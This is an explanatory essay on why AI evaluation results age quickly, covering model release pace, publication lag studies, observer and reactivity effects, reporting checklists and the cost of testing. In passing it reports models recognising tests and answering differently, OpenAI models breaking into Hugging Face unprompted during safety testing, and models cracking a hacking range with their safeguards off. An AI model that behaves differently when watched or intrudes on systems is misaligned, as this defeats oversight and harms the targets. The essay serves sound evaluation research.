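# Studying AI systems that keep changing, and the observer effect in AI evaluation

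## Why a measurement of an AI system may not last

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and academics, governments and buyers run their own to find out what the released model is good for and where it fails. Most testing methods, in AI as in medicine or engineering, assume that the thing tested will still exist, largely unchanged, when somebody reads the result. That assumption often fails for AI because developers replace their models every few months and revise them in between, and because the tests themselves influence what developers build next.

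In August 2025, GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 74.9% on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses this figure to show how much scores can change from one model to the next. The test has 500 problems from public software projects. For each one, the model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair. It then writes its own repair, and it passes if the new code passes a set of hidden checks.

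Nothing since then has made that result false. Iacono attributes the problem partly to grammar. "Model X, tested in month Y, scored Z" is a dated observation and stays true, whereas "Large language models score Z" is a claim about a whole group of systems, the text-trained AI behind most chatbots, and that group keeps changing.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists seven main releases since the 74.9% result: GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The 74.9% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of OpenAI's current models.

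The score's second weakness is in the test itself. In the six months after GPT-5, the best result rose only to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how researchers had GPT-5 question three newer models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI concluded that a rising score increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting the score.

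Some of the trouble came from errors in the test. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that rejected correct fixes. Those flaws affected about 82 of the test's 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the answers should score no higher than about 84%, and the score of 80.9% was already close to that. OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but the best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

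### What the name on a result refers to

"GPT-5" in the sentence above looks like the name of one thing. Often such a name covers several.

A model, in the narrow sense, is the set of numerical parameters that training produces. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that a researcher can request by name. An alias is a general name whose underlying model the provider can change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used both. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation on, however, Anthropic's names without a date are also fixed snapshots, so a missing date doesn't show that a name is an alias. Anthropic warns users about this in its documentation.

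Some aliases are switched to new models often. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI introduced chat-latest, an alias for whichever model ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI pointed it to newer versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. A researcher who pooled chat-latest's answers from June to October would have combined answers from at least three systems.

An AI system can change even when its specific model name does not. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026. Three days later, without changing the name, it repaired a fault in how the service encoded images, which had made the model worse at understanding them. OpenAI advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

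The harness, which is the prompts, tools and software around a model during a test or in use, can also change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judges that the harness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's own ability does. In November 2026, OpenAI began selling existing models with a harness for clinical questions that searches a dedicated index of medical sources. A doctor can learn something about the clinical version from a test of the ordinary one, but it is hard to say how much.

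The public mostly uses AI models through products, such as the ChatGPT or Claude app, which add further layers around the model. The documentation page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* links to a separate set of standing instructions for that model in the company's apps, and to a method for retrying refused requests on a different Claude model. Iacono notes that requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards could go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A study of how "Claude Fable 5" handled dangerous questions may therefore include answers from a different model.

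A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models available at a given date, though not necessarily the best at every task, so the models that qualify change over time. GPT-5 was a frontier model in August 2025. A finding about "frontier models" from that month is about a group of models, none of which is still at the frontier.

### How many successors appear before publication

A rough calculation shows how far behind a study will be. Let L be the number of months between the researchers' choice of a model and the publication of their results, and let R be the average number of months between releases. The number of successors that appear in the meantime is then about

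N ≈ L / R

If a new version of an AI system is released every six months, three will come out during a trial that takes 18 months. A preprint, a paper that its authors post before peer review, might take only two months. Even then, about one preprint in three will cover a version that has been succeeded by the time the paper is posted.

Six months is generous, though. Between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, OpenAI released a new main model about every 67 days, which makes R about 2.2. At that pace, the trial falls eight releases behind and the two-month preprint nearly one. These figures cover only OpenAI and exclude its smaller and specialised models.

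A medical trial from Oxford comes close to the 18-month case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without them.

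Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. *Nature Medicine* received the manuscript in May 2025, accepted it in October and published it online on 9 February 2026. That makes L about 17.6 months, of which the experiment took less than two. Nearly all of the delay came from analysis, writing, review and production, so recruiting faster would hardly have helped. Meanwhile OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, among others. Four days after the article appeared, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). Programmers could still use GPT-4o, and anyone could download the parameters of Llama 3, an open-weight model, and keep them unchanged. Other researchers could therefore still repeat much of the experiment, but no longer on the models most people were using.

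Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used the trial as its main example of research that is out of date when it appears. That is a fair description of the models, but it goes too far as a verdict on the trial, because N counts releases and doesn't measure how much each one changed. The trial's central finding was that information got lost between people and chatbots, because people left out symptoms and overlooked correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether ordinary users would benefit. The release of three successors, or eight, doesn't settle that question, but it does mean that someone has to check.

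The formula also assumes that researchers can keep using the model they chose, which may not be possible in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from the app on 11 March 2026, just under four months after releasing it. With R that short, the model can be removed before a long trial in the app ends.

### What "observer effect" means

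Developers make the changes described so far for their own reasons. Testing a system may also change it. People often call this an observer effect, but the phrase has several meanings, and not all of them fit AI.

In physics, the observer effect is the disturbance that a measuring instrument causes. A tyre gauge, for example, lets out a little air and so lowers the pressure it measures. Popular accounts often bring in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and confuse two claims. The first, which physicists have proved, is that a quantum state contains some uncertainty whether or not anyone measures it. The second, Heisenberg's original idea, is that measuring a particle's position more precisely must disturb its momentum more, so that error multiplied by disturbance can never fall below a fixed bound. Rozema, Darabi and colleagues (2012), in *Violation of Heisenberg's Measurement-Disturbance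 Relationship by Weak Measurements*, tested the equivalent rule for two components of the polarisation of single photons. They measured each photon very gently before it entered a measuring apparatus and fully afterwards, and the product fell below the bound at every setting they tried. The apparatus still disturbed the photons, but less than the rule required, so even in quantum physics researchers need to measure the size of the disturbance rather than assume it.

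Little of this applies to AI. Asking a model a question does not change its stored parameters, and unless the product keeps a memory of earlier conversations, a new session starts with no trace of the last one. Evaluators can therefore repeat a test many times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which they could not do with a patient or a pupil. For example, OpenAI looked at 64 independent runs of the same model when it chose which SWE-bench problems to audit.

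People react to being studied, and the standard example is the Hawthorne effect. From 1924 to 1927, engineers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, near Chicago, varied the lighting and recorded how quickly women there assembled telephone parts. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data, which scholars had long thought lost, in two archives and called the familiar story "entirely fictional". Output jumped just as much on Mondays when the engineers left the lighting alone as on Mondays when they changed it.

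Levitt and List did find some weaker signs of an effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher during experiments, but the difference vanished when they compared days within the same room and month. Workers also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight.

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) gathered 19 studies, nearly all in health research, that tested whether being studied changes people's behaviour. Twelve found a statistically significant effect. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, being studied raised the odds of the behaviour in question by about 17%. In the five randomised trials among them, the figure was 6%, with a margin of error that included zero. The studies differed so much in what they did to people that the reviewers doubted whether a single effect explained all the results.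 Being studied can therefore change what people do, but there is no standard figure for how much.

Reactivity is the wider term for a change that measurement causes in the thing measured. AI models can show something like human reactivity because some of them can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. This can happen if training has taught a model to respond to some difference between test questions and ordinary requests, even if the model does not mind being watched. Levitt and List cautioned, based on the Hawthorne data, that such an effect is not guaranteed and that its size depends on the setting. The same caution seems right for AI models.

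The observer effect also has an institutional meaning. Once people are rewarded for scoring well on a measure, they work to raise the score, and the measure stops tracking what it used to stand for. This is called Goodhart's law, and it fits AI very well because a developer can train a model directly on the kind of task used in a test.

### How testing feeds back into AI systems

Reactivity can reach an AI system by three routes, which work at different speeds and call for different remedies.

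One reason a measurement may not last is that developers read about a weakness and train the next model to remove it. Axios quotes the computer scientist Mark Finlayson as saying that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Users' comments can have the same effect as formal tests. OpenAI has written that complaints about the loss of GPT-4o "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A critical study may therefore help to make its own findings out of date, which benefits users but creates a problem for anyone who keeps citing the study.

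Measuring AI systems can also change them through their training data, even if nobody intends it. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and a published test becomes part of that text. This leads to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Not all contamination is an observer effect. In one SWE-bench problem, the hidden checks required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which OpenAI reproduces, mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The software's public release notes contain this information, so the model could have learned it even if nobody had built SWE-bench. Measuring put copies of the test on the web, but the public code used to create its problems was already there.

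Finally, a model may detect signs that it is being evaluated and answer differently because of them. This change happens during the run that produces the score, not later or in a successor model.

Preventing a system from being adapted to a test does not necessarily prevent it from recognising that it is being evaluated. If a researcher preserves a snapshot from before a test is published, the snapshot cannot be adapted to that test because its parameters no longer change, but it may still recognise an evaluation. Similarly, keeping questions secret keeps the answers out of the training data, but the system may still recognise the test from its format.

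The problems of pace and reactivity therefore need separate answers. The first is whether any observer, such as a university, a company, a government institute or a team that uses AI to do the testing, can learn things about AI systems that still hold by the time others rely on them. The second is whether observers can find out how much their own testing has changed the result, and correct for it.

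## How far published studies lag behind current models

The Oxford trial was published 16 months after its last participant finished, a delay that may not be typical. Two 2026 studies measured the lag across thousands of papers, and both found that published research is falling further behind the newest models. Their estimates of the lag depend heavily on what the researchers assumed when papers left out basic facts, such as the test date.

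### The distance from the frontier

For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, along with a large mixed group.

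To compare models, the two researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they took the highest-scoring model tested and subtracted its score from that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test.

The median gap to the frontier model was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the best one. About 17% of papers tested the frontier model, while a quarter had a gap of more than 16 points. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education.

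The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Researchers were therefore adopting better models only about two-thirds as fast as those models appeared.

That growth was not steady. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. The 2023 figure equals the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model researchers tested most, and GPT-4. In 2024 GPT-4 became the most common choice, which probably explains why the gap shrank. GPT-4 was still the most common choice in the third quarter of 2025, when the best models were well ahead of it.

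Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether each abstract drew its conclusion about the model tested or about "AI" in general. They estimate that 52.5% generalised to AI, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. The DeepSeek model missed roughly a quarter of such abstracts, so they corrected its count using 231 papers they had coded by hand. The two coders disagreed on some papers, and the estimate would be 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. They also counted all general claims alike, whether a paper tested one weak model or a broad set of frontier models.

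### What the gap consists of

A paper can fall behind the frontier because the model it tests is old, which Gringras and Salahshoor call temporal lag. It can also fall behind because the researchers picked a smaller or cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, was available. Gringras and Salahshoor call this tier lag, and they count it only if the developer released the two models within 90 days of each other.

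Among the 4,014 papers with such a stronger sibling, the median tier lag was 12.63 points. The median has to be positive because a paper is included only if a stronger sibling exists. Of these papers, 2,588 involve the same pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 changes the gap to 91 days and lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability scale, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median tier lag is zero.

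The last component is unreported configuration, the settings that affect the result but that the paper leaves out. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Of the 1,044 papers that tested a model with this ability, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on. Among the papers whose full text was available, 21.2% stated this in the full text. Only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools, such as web search, stated whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied.

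When a paper omits its test settings, readers can't tell whether the researchers tested the model well. To illustrate how much settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor traced a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% down to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning or tools. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements with that test, and each of those also swaps in an older model. The example shows that losses can compound, but it is a poor guide to their size.

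Gringras and Salahshoor don't combine the three components into one score, because readers may reasonably weigh them differently. For instance, a hospital choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one needs results on the cheap one, so tier lag is not a defect for that hospital.

### What missing dates do to the headline figure

Gringras and Salahshoor needed the date of each test to identify the frontier at that time, but only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could process for dates gave one. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

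The 180 days approximate the usual time between submitting a paper and publishing it. But researchers have to run the test, analyse the results and write them up before submitting, so many tests must have happened more than 180 days before publication. For those tests, the rule compares the model with competitors that did not yet exist.

The Oxford trial shows how far off the rule can be. Bean and colleagues reported their dates, but if they hadn't, the rule would have placed their experiment on 13 August 2025, ten months after it ended and six days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The rule would then have compared GPT-4o with a model that scores 150, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models when the trial began, scores 130.

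For preprints, the error can be in the opposite direction, because researchers often post them soon after finishing the work. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 12.63 points in journals and 2.91 on the preprint server arXiv, but they assumed the same 180 days for both, which may explain some of the difference.

The headline figure changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
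|---|---|
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test 180 days before publication (headline) | 10.45 |
| Test 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated test date | 3.52 |
| Headline rule, without papers that mention an unspecified "ChatGPT" | 7.49 |
| Headline rule, with "ChatGPT" taken to mean the best model it then offered | 2.21 |

In the 746 papers that state their test date, the median gap is 3.52, a third of the headline figure of 10.45 and equal to between three and four months of progress at the frontier. But these papers aren't a random sample. Medical papers give a date much more often than coding papers do (28% against 5%), and papers with readable full text come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, the latter being the year with the smallest gap. Some of the difference between the two medians could therefore be due to the selection of papers.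 Still, assuming a delay of a year for all the undated papers brings the overall median to 3.83, which suggests that a delay of 180 days is too short.

The last two rows of the table cover papers that refer only to "ChatGPT", without naming the model. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest candidate with a score. They could check 189 of them against a model named in the full text. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 cases and made no difference in the other 70. Correcting those 189 papers left the overall median at 10.45, but more than 1,700 others remain unchecked.

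The direction of the result is fairly certain. The median and the yearly growth both stay above zero on all three capability scales under every delay tested, although a delay of 365 days reduces the growth from 4.07 points to 1.83. The size is much less certain, and 10.45 shouldn't be quoted without the assumption behind it.

### The lag in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the gap in time rather than in capability scores. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. They defined evaluation lag as the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. They could calculate it for 5,775 records, because the rest named no model with a known release date in the title or abstract.

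The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

The lag would be zero only if researchers tested a model and published the results in the quarter of its release. Some growth in the lag is also to be expected, even if researchers carry on as before. Suppose they study a single model family and its developer stops releasing new versions. Each quarter then adds one quarter to the lag of new papers. Zero lag and zero growth are therefore both misleading standards for a healthy field.

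Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated how much. They fixed each model family's share of the literature at its 2023 level and let only the lag within each family change. Families that kept receiving new versions stayed fairly current in this calculation, while discontinued ones aged. The mean lag would then have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026, instead of the observed 6.08. In the fixed version it grew by 0.753 quarters per quarter, and in reality by 0.329. The share of the growth that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is

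1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

or 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. Medical researchers did update their choice of models, at a little more than half the rate needed to stop the lag from growing.

The average lag depends heavily on the study's decision to count "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5, whose last release in the study's table dates from early 2023. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT together account for 2,070 records, with a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The study would assign a lag of 13 quarters to a spring 2026 paper that tested the model ChatGPT was running at the time but called it only "ChatGPT".

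Gringras and Salahshoor made almost the same assumption, so the agreement between the two studies is less independent than it seems. But the growth in the lag doesn't depend on that assumption. Among medical records that name a model family still receiving releases in 2024 or later, the lag grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter. This subset excludes records that name only GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT. In the *Frontier Lag* data, the gap grew slightly faster without the papers that mention ChatGPT without specifying a version.

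### Slow research or old models

The lag is usually explained by the slowness of research. Axios, for example, points to the time that study, writing and peer review take. If this explanation is right, the most careful designs should be the furthest behind, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial named a model that was seven quarters old when the trial appeared, while the median preprint named one that was one quarter old. After adjusting for publication date, they found that trials trailed other empirical studies by 4.62 quarters. However, the difference in means was only 1.57 quarters, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

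Bin Tareaf and colleagues then looked only at studies of families still under development, and the extra lag of the trials disappeared. The difference was 0.02 quarters, with a confidence interval from about -0.5 to 0.5. Trials stood out because 62% of them had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. They concluded that the lag comes mainly from researchers' choice of models, which researchers could change, and much less from the time that rigorous work takes.

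The evidence for this encouraging finding is thin, because only 22 randomised trials named a model family still under development. The researchers accept that so few trials can't rule out a remaining effect of slowness.

How they count is a more serious problem. They measure the lag from the release of the newest version in a model family available at publication, even if the researchers tested an older one. The Oxford trial used GPT-4o, which came out in the second quarter of 2024. By the time the trial appeared in the first quarter of 2026, the newest release in the GPT-4 family was GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025. The method therefore gives the trial a lag of three quarters, although the model it tested was seven quarters old. As long as a developer keeps updating a family, even a very slow trial of it will look fairly current, so it is unsurprising that slowness has no visible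 effect in this group.

The "discontinued" group has the opposite problem. A team that chose ChatGPT in spring 2023, when GPT-3.5 was new, would count as having tested a discontinued family if it published in 2025. Trials are also the empirical studies least likely to name a version in the title or abstract (50% do, against 83% of comparative evaluations), so reading "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 may affect them more than other studies. Some of the 62% could be trials that took a long time or didn't clearly describe the model they tested.

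The capability scores allow a rough comparison of the two causes of the lag, model choice and publication delay. The 3.52-point gap in papers with a stated test date already existed on the day of the test, so peer review can't have caused it. The researchers had chosen, or could only get, something below the best model. After the test, the frontier kept rising by about 12.5 points a year. Six months between test and publication would add about 6 points to the gap, and the Oxford trial's 16 months would add about 17. For someone reading a typical paper on the day it appears, the delay probably matters more than the original choice of model, though neither study can establish how much each contributes. Gringras and Salahshoor think that cost and access also influence which models researchers test, but they didn't measure this influence.

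### The Oxford trial and its critics

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, objected that the Oxford trial covered only three models, as Axios reported. ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2 by the time the article appeared. Command R+ had never been as prominent as Claude or Gemini.

Bean and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it had the most users, and Llama 3 because developers were likely to build specialised medical models on its open parameters. They chose Command R+ because it searched the internet before answering, which might have made it more reliable. In August 2024 these were sensible models for a study of what the public might use. Most of the trial's lag came later, so selecting old models is not always the main reason a rigorous study is out of date.

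In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current models were significantly better at health questions than the one tested in the trial. According to OpenAI's internal data, they were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

That improvement addresses a failure the trial found. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. A model that asks more questions should do better in such conversations.

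But missing information explains only part of the poor results. The models had a 95% success rate on their own and mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases when talking with participants, depending on the model, but the participants' success rate was only 34.5%. The larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. One reason may be that the models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were right, so participants had to choose from a mostly wrong list. Follow-up questions might shorten that list, but OpenAI's figures measure what the model does, not what people decide afterwards.

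Higher benchmark scores wouldn't show that newer models help the public more. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with model scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, the model scores were above 80% while fewer than 20% of participants had succeeded. When GPT-4o played simulated patients in place of the participants, it did better than real people, and the cases in which it named the right conditions didn't predict those in which real people did. The only good way to learn whether GPT-5.2 helps the public more than GPT-4o did is to repeat the trial with people.

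Gringras and Salahshoor warn against dismissing a result because the model is old: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They measured how far the models lagged behind the frontier but didn't rerun any study to see whether its conclusion would change. They also found no evidence for the common suspicion that papers reporting AI failures use older models than papers reporting successes. The models behind negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A critic therefore needs a specific reason to reject a negative finding, such as evidence, in the Oxford case, that people now make better decisions with the newer models.

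A fairer complaint is about how the result was reported as it spread. The article's abstract names all three models, but the press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes the finding as being about AI chatbots in general. In *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, from BRC Oxford, a health research centre in the city, Bean says that interacting with people is a challenge "even for top LLMs". GPT-4o could reasonably be called a top LLM when the trial began, but not by 2026. The headline in The Star then used the present tense, saying that health advice from chatbots "is" frequently wrong. The report below it mentions that the models had probably changed, but a reader who stops at the headline will miss that.

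### What a reporting checklist can fix

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test language models. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

- which model the researchers tested, how they reached it and when
- which tier it belongs to, why they chose that tier and what they compared it with
- how they set it up, including reasoning mode, tools and prompts
- how many times they ran each question, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence

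Under one proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it omits any of three core items: the exact name of the model, the kind of claim the paper makes (about the frontier, models in practical use or a particular tier) and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Stating all three takes about two sentences. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini and presented the result as the limit of what AI can do would fail.

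The core items don't include the test date, which is odd because missing dates cause much of the uncertainty in *Frontier Lag* itself. A separate specification of VERSIO-AI does make a missing date or model version grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The date seems worth requiring, because a reader who has it and the exact model name can look up what else was available at the time, and even a vague name like "ChatGPT" becomes much easier to interpret with a date.

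Behavioural scientists have arrived at similar requirements. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* presents a list based on expert consensus. The core items of the *GUIDE-LLM checklist* include the model's version and the date of access.

Under CONSORT-AI, a set of reporting standards for clinical trials of AI, authors have been expected to state the algorithm's version since 2020. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues found no version or equivalent detail for half of the randomised trials that named a model, and they want journals to enforce the rule when authors submit. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some of those trials may give the version in the full text. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 96.9% gave the model version but only 50.9% gave the date it was queried.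 At leading journals, it may therefore be more important to enforce reporting of the query date than of the version.

Even a complete checklist only describes the test that took place. It can't show whether a newer model would have done better, or whether the prompts were good, since an author can report a poor prompt in full. It also can't make a withdrawn model available again, and it has little influence on press releases and headlines. Bean and colleagues named their models, gave their dates and registered their plan in advance, but the public still heard about "AI chatbots" in general.

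A checklist doesn't give researchers access to better models. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that testing frontier models is expensive, and that without money for access, independent academics may have only older or free versions to study while well-funded groups close to the industry study the newest ones. They suggest that research funders pay for access and require full reporting in return, but they have not estimated how much this would narrow the gap.

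## The time, access and tools that evaluators have

Paying for access would give academics better access to commercial models, but it would not give them more time or tests hard enough for the newest models. Evaluators inside governments and AI companies already have much better access, and they still report a shortage of time and of sufficiently hard tests.

### What an evaluation costs

Suppose a test has T tasks and a model works on each for h hours. Evaluators repeat each task r times, because a model's results vary from run to run, and they test V versions of the model. The model's total working time, in hours, is then

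M = T × h × r × V

To learn how hard the tasks are, evaluators often ask human experts to do them too. If k experts attempt every task and need e hours for each, the human comparison takes

E = T × k × e

hours. Evaluators can reuse that comparison for later models, as long as the test stays the same.

V can be larger than the number of models a company releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report released with the model, describes tests of several versions from different points in training, some with safety training and some without. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each autonomous research test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, normally repeats each task 10 times, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

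AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. On its hacking tests, the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every eight months, for models released up to October 2025. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound, so the doubling time may have been shorter. A test's tasks need to lengthen at about the same rate for it to stay difficult.

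Take a test with 50 tasks of one hour, 10 repetitions, four versions and three experts per task, and assume that the model needs as long as a person. Two years bring three doublings:

| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each task | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Model time, all four versions | 2,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Expert time | 150 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Time to test one version, with 20 runs at once | 25 hours | 200 hours |

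At first, the evaluators can test a new version in about a day. Two years later they need more than eight days, so they can't finish if the developer gives them a week. The expert time they need grows from about four person-weeks to 30.

The Information reported that researchers at the International Conference on Machine Learning described the same trend in July. Models can now work on a task for hours or days, so testing them can take just as long. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

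The assumption that a model needs as long as a person is weak, though, and better models can be faster. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, never did. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

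At that price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost around $2,000. Creating the test took far more work. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI releases about two main models every five months. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

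Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some doubt about the success rate. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. More runs would settle that cheaply, but they would not show how models perform on other networks. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. To find out how much such details matter, AISI would have to build more networks, which is slow and expensive.

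Some test materials are also expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI for others, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Once the flaw becomes public, the task no longer tests whether a model can find an unpublished one.

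### How long outside testers get

In the same July 2026 article, some outside evaluators said they now had days with a new model before its release, where they used to have weeks. According to the article, several groups often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap. In the example above, a cap that allowed 5 runs at once instead of 20 would stretch the 200 hours to 800, or about a month.

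When time is short, evaluators can run fewer tasks or fewer repetitions, but they lose precision. For a task that a model solves half the time, 10 runs give a success rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Halving that error takes 40 runs. A short evaluation window therefore makes it harder to notice the moderate changes from the previous model that frequent releases tend to bring.

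Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation group METR, attributes these problems to evaluators' dependence on access that companies give voluntarily. He told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a legal right to test a model for two months would not make a flaw cheaper to buy or a network quicker to build.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, thinks that testing just before release comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. For example, a week before the article, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, before staff may use it internally. This moves the company's own testing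 earlier, but it doesn't help outside evaluators unless they also get access earlier.

### What a government institute can see

AISI is probably the best placed of the outside observers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years. It can also test versions of models that the public never gets. For Zero Energy, it used OpenAI's models without their safeguards against hacking.

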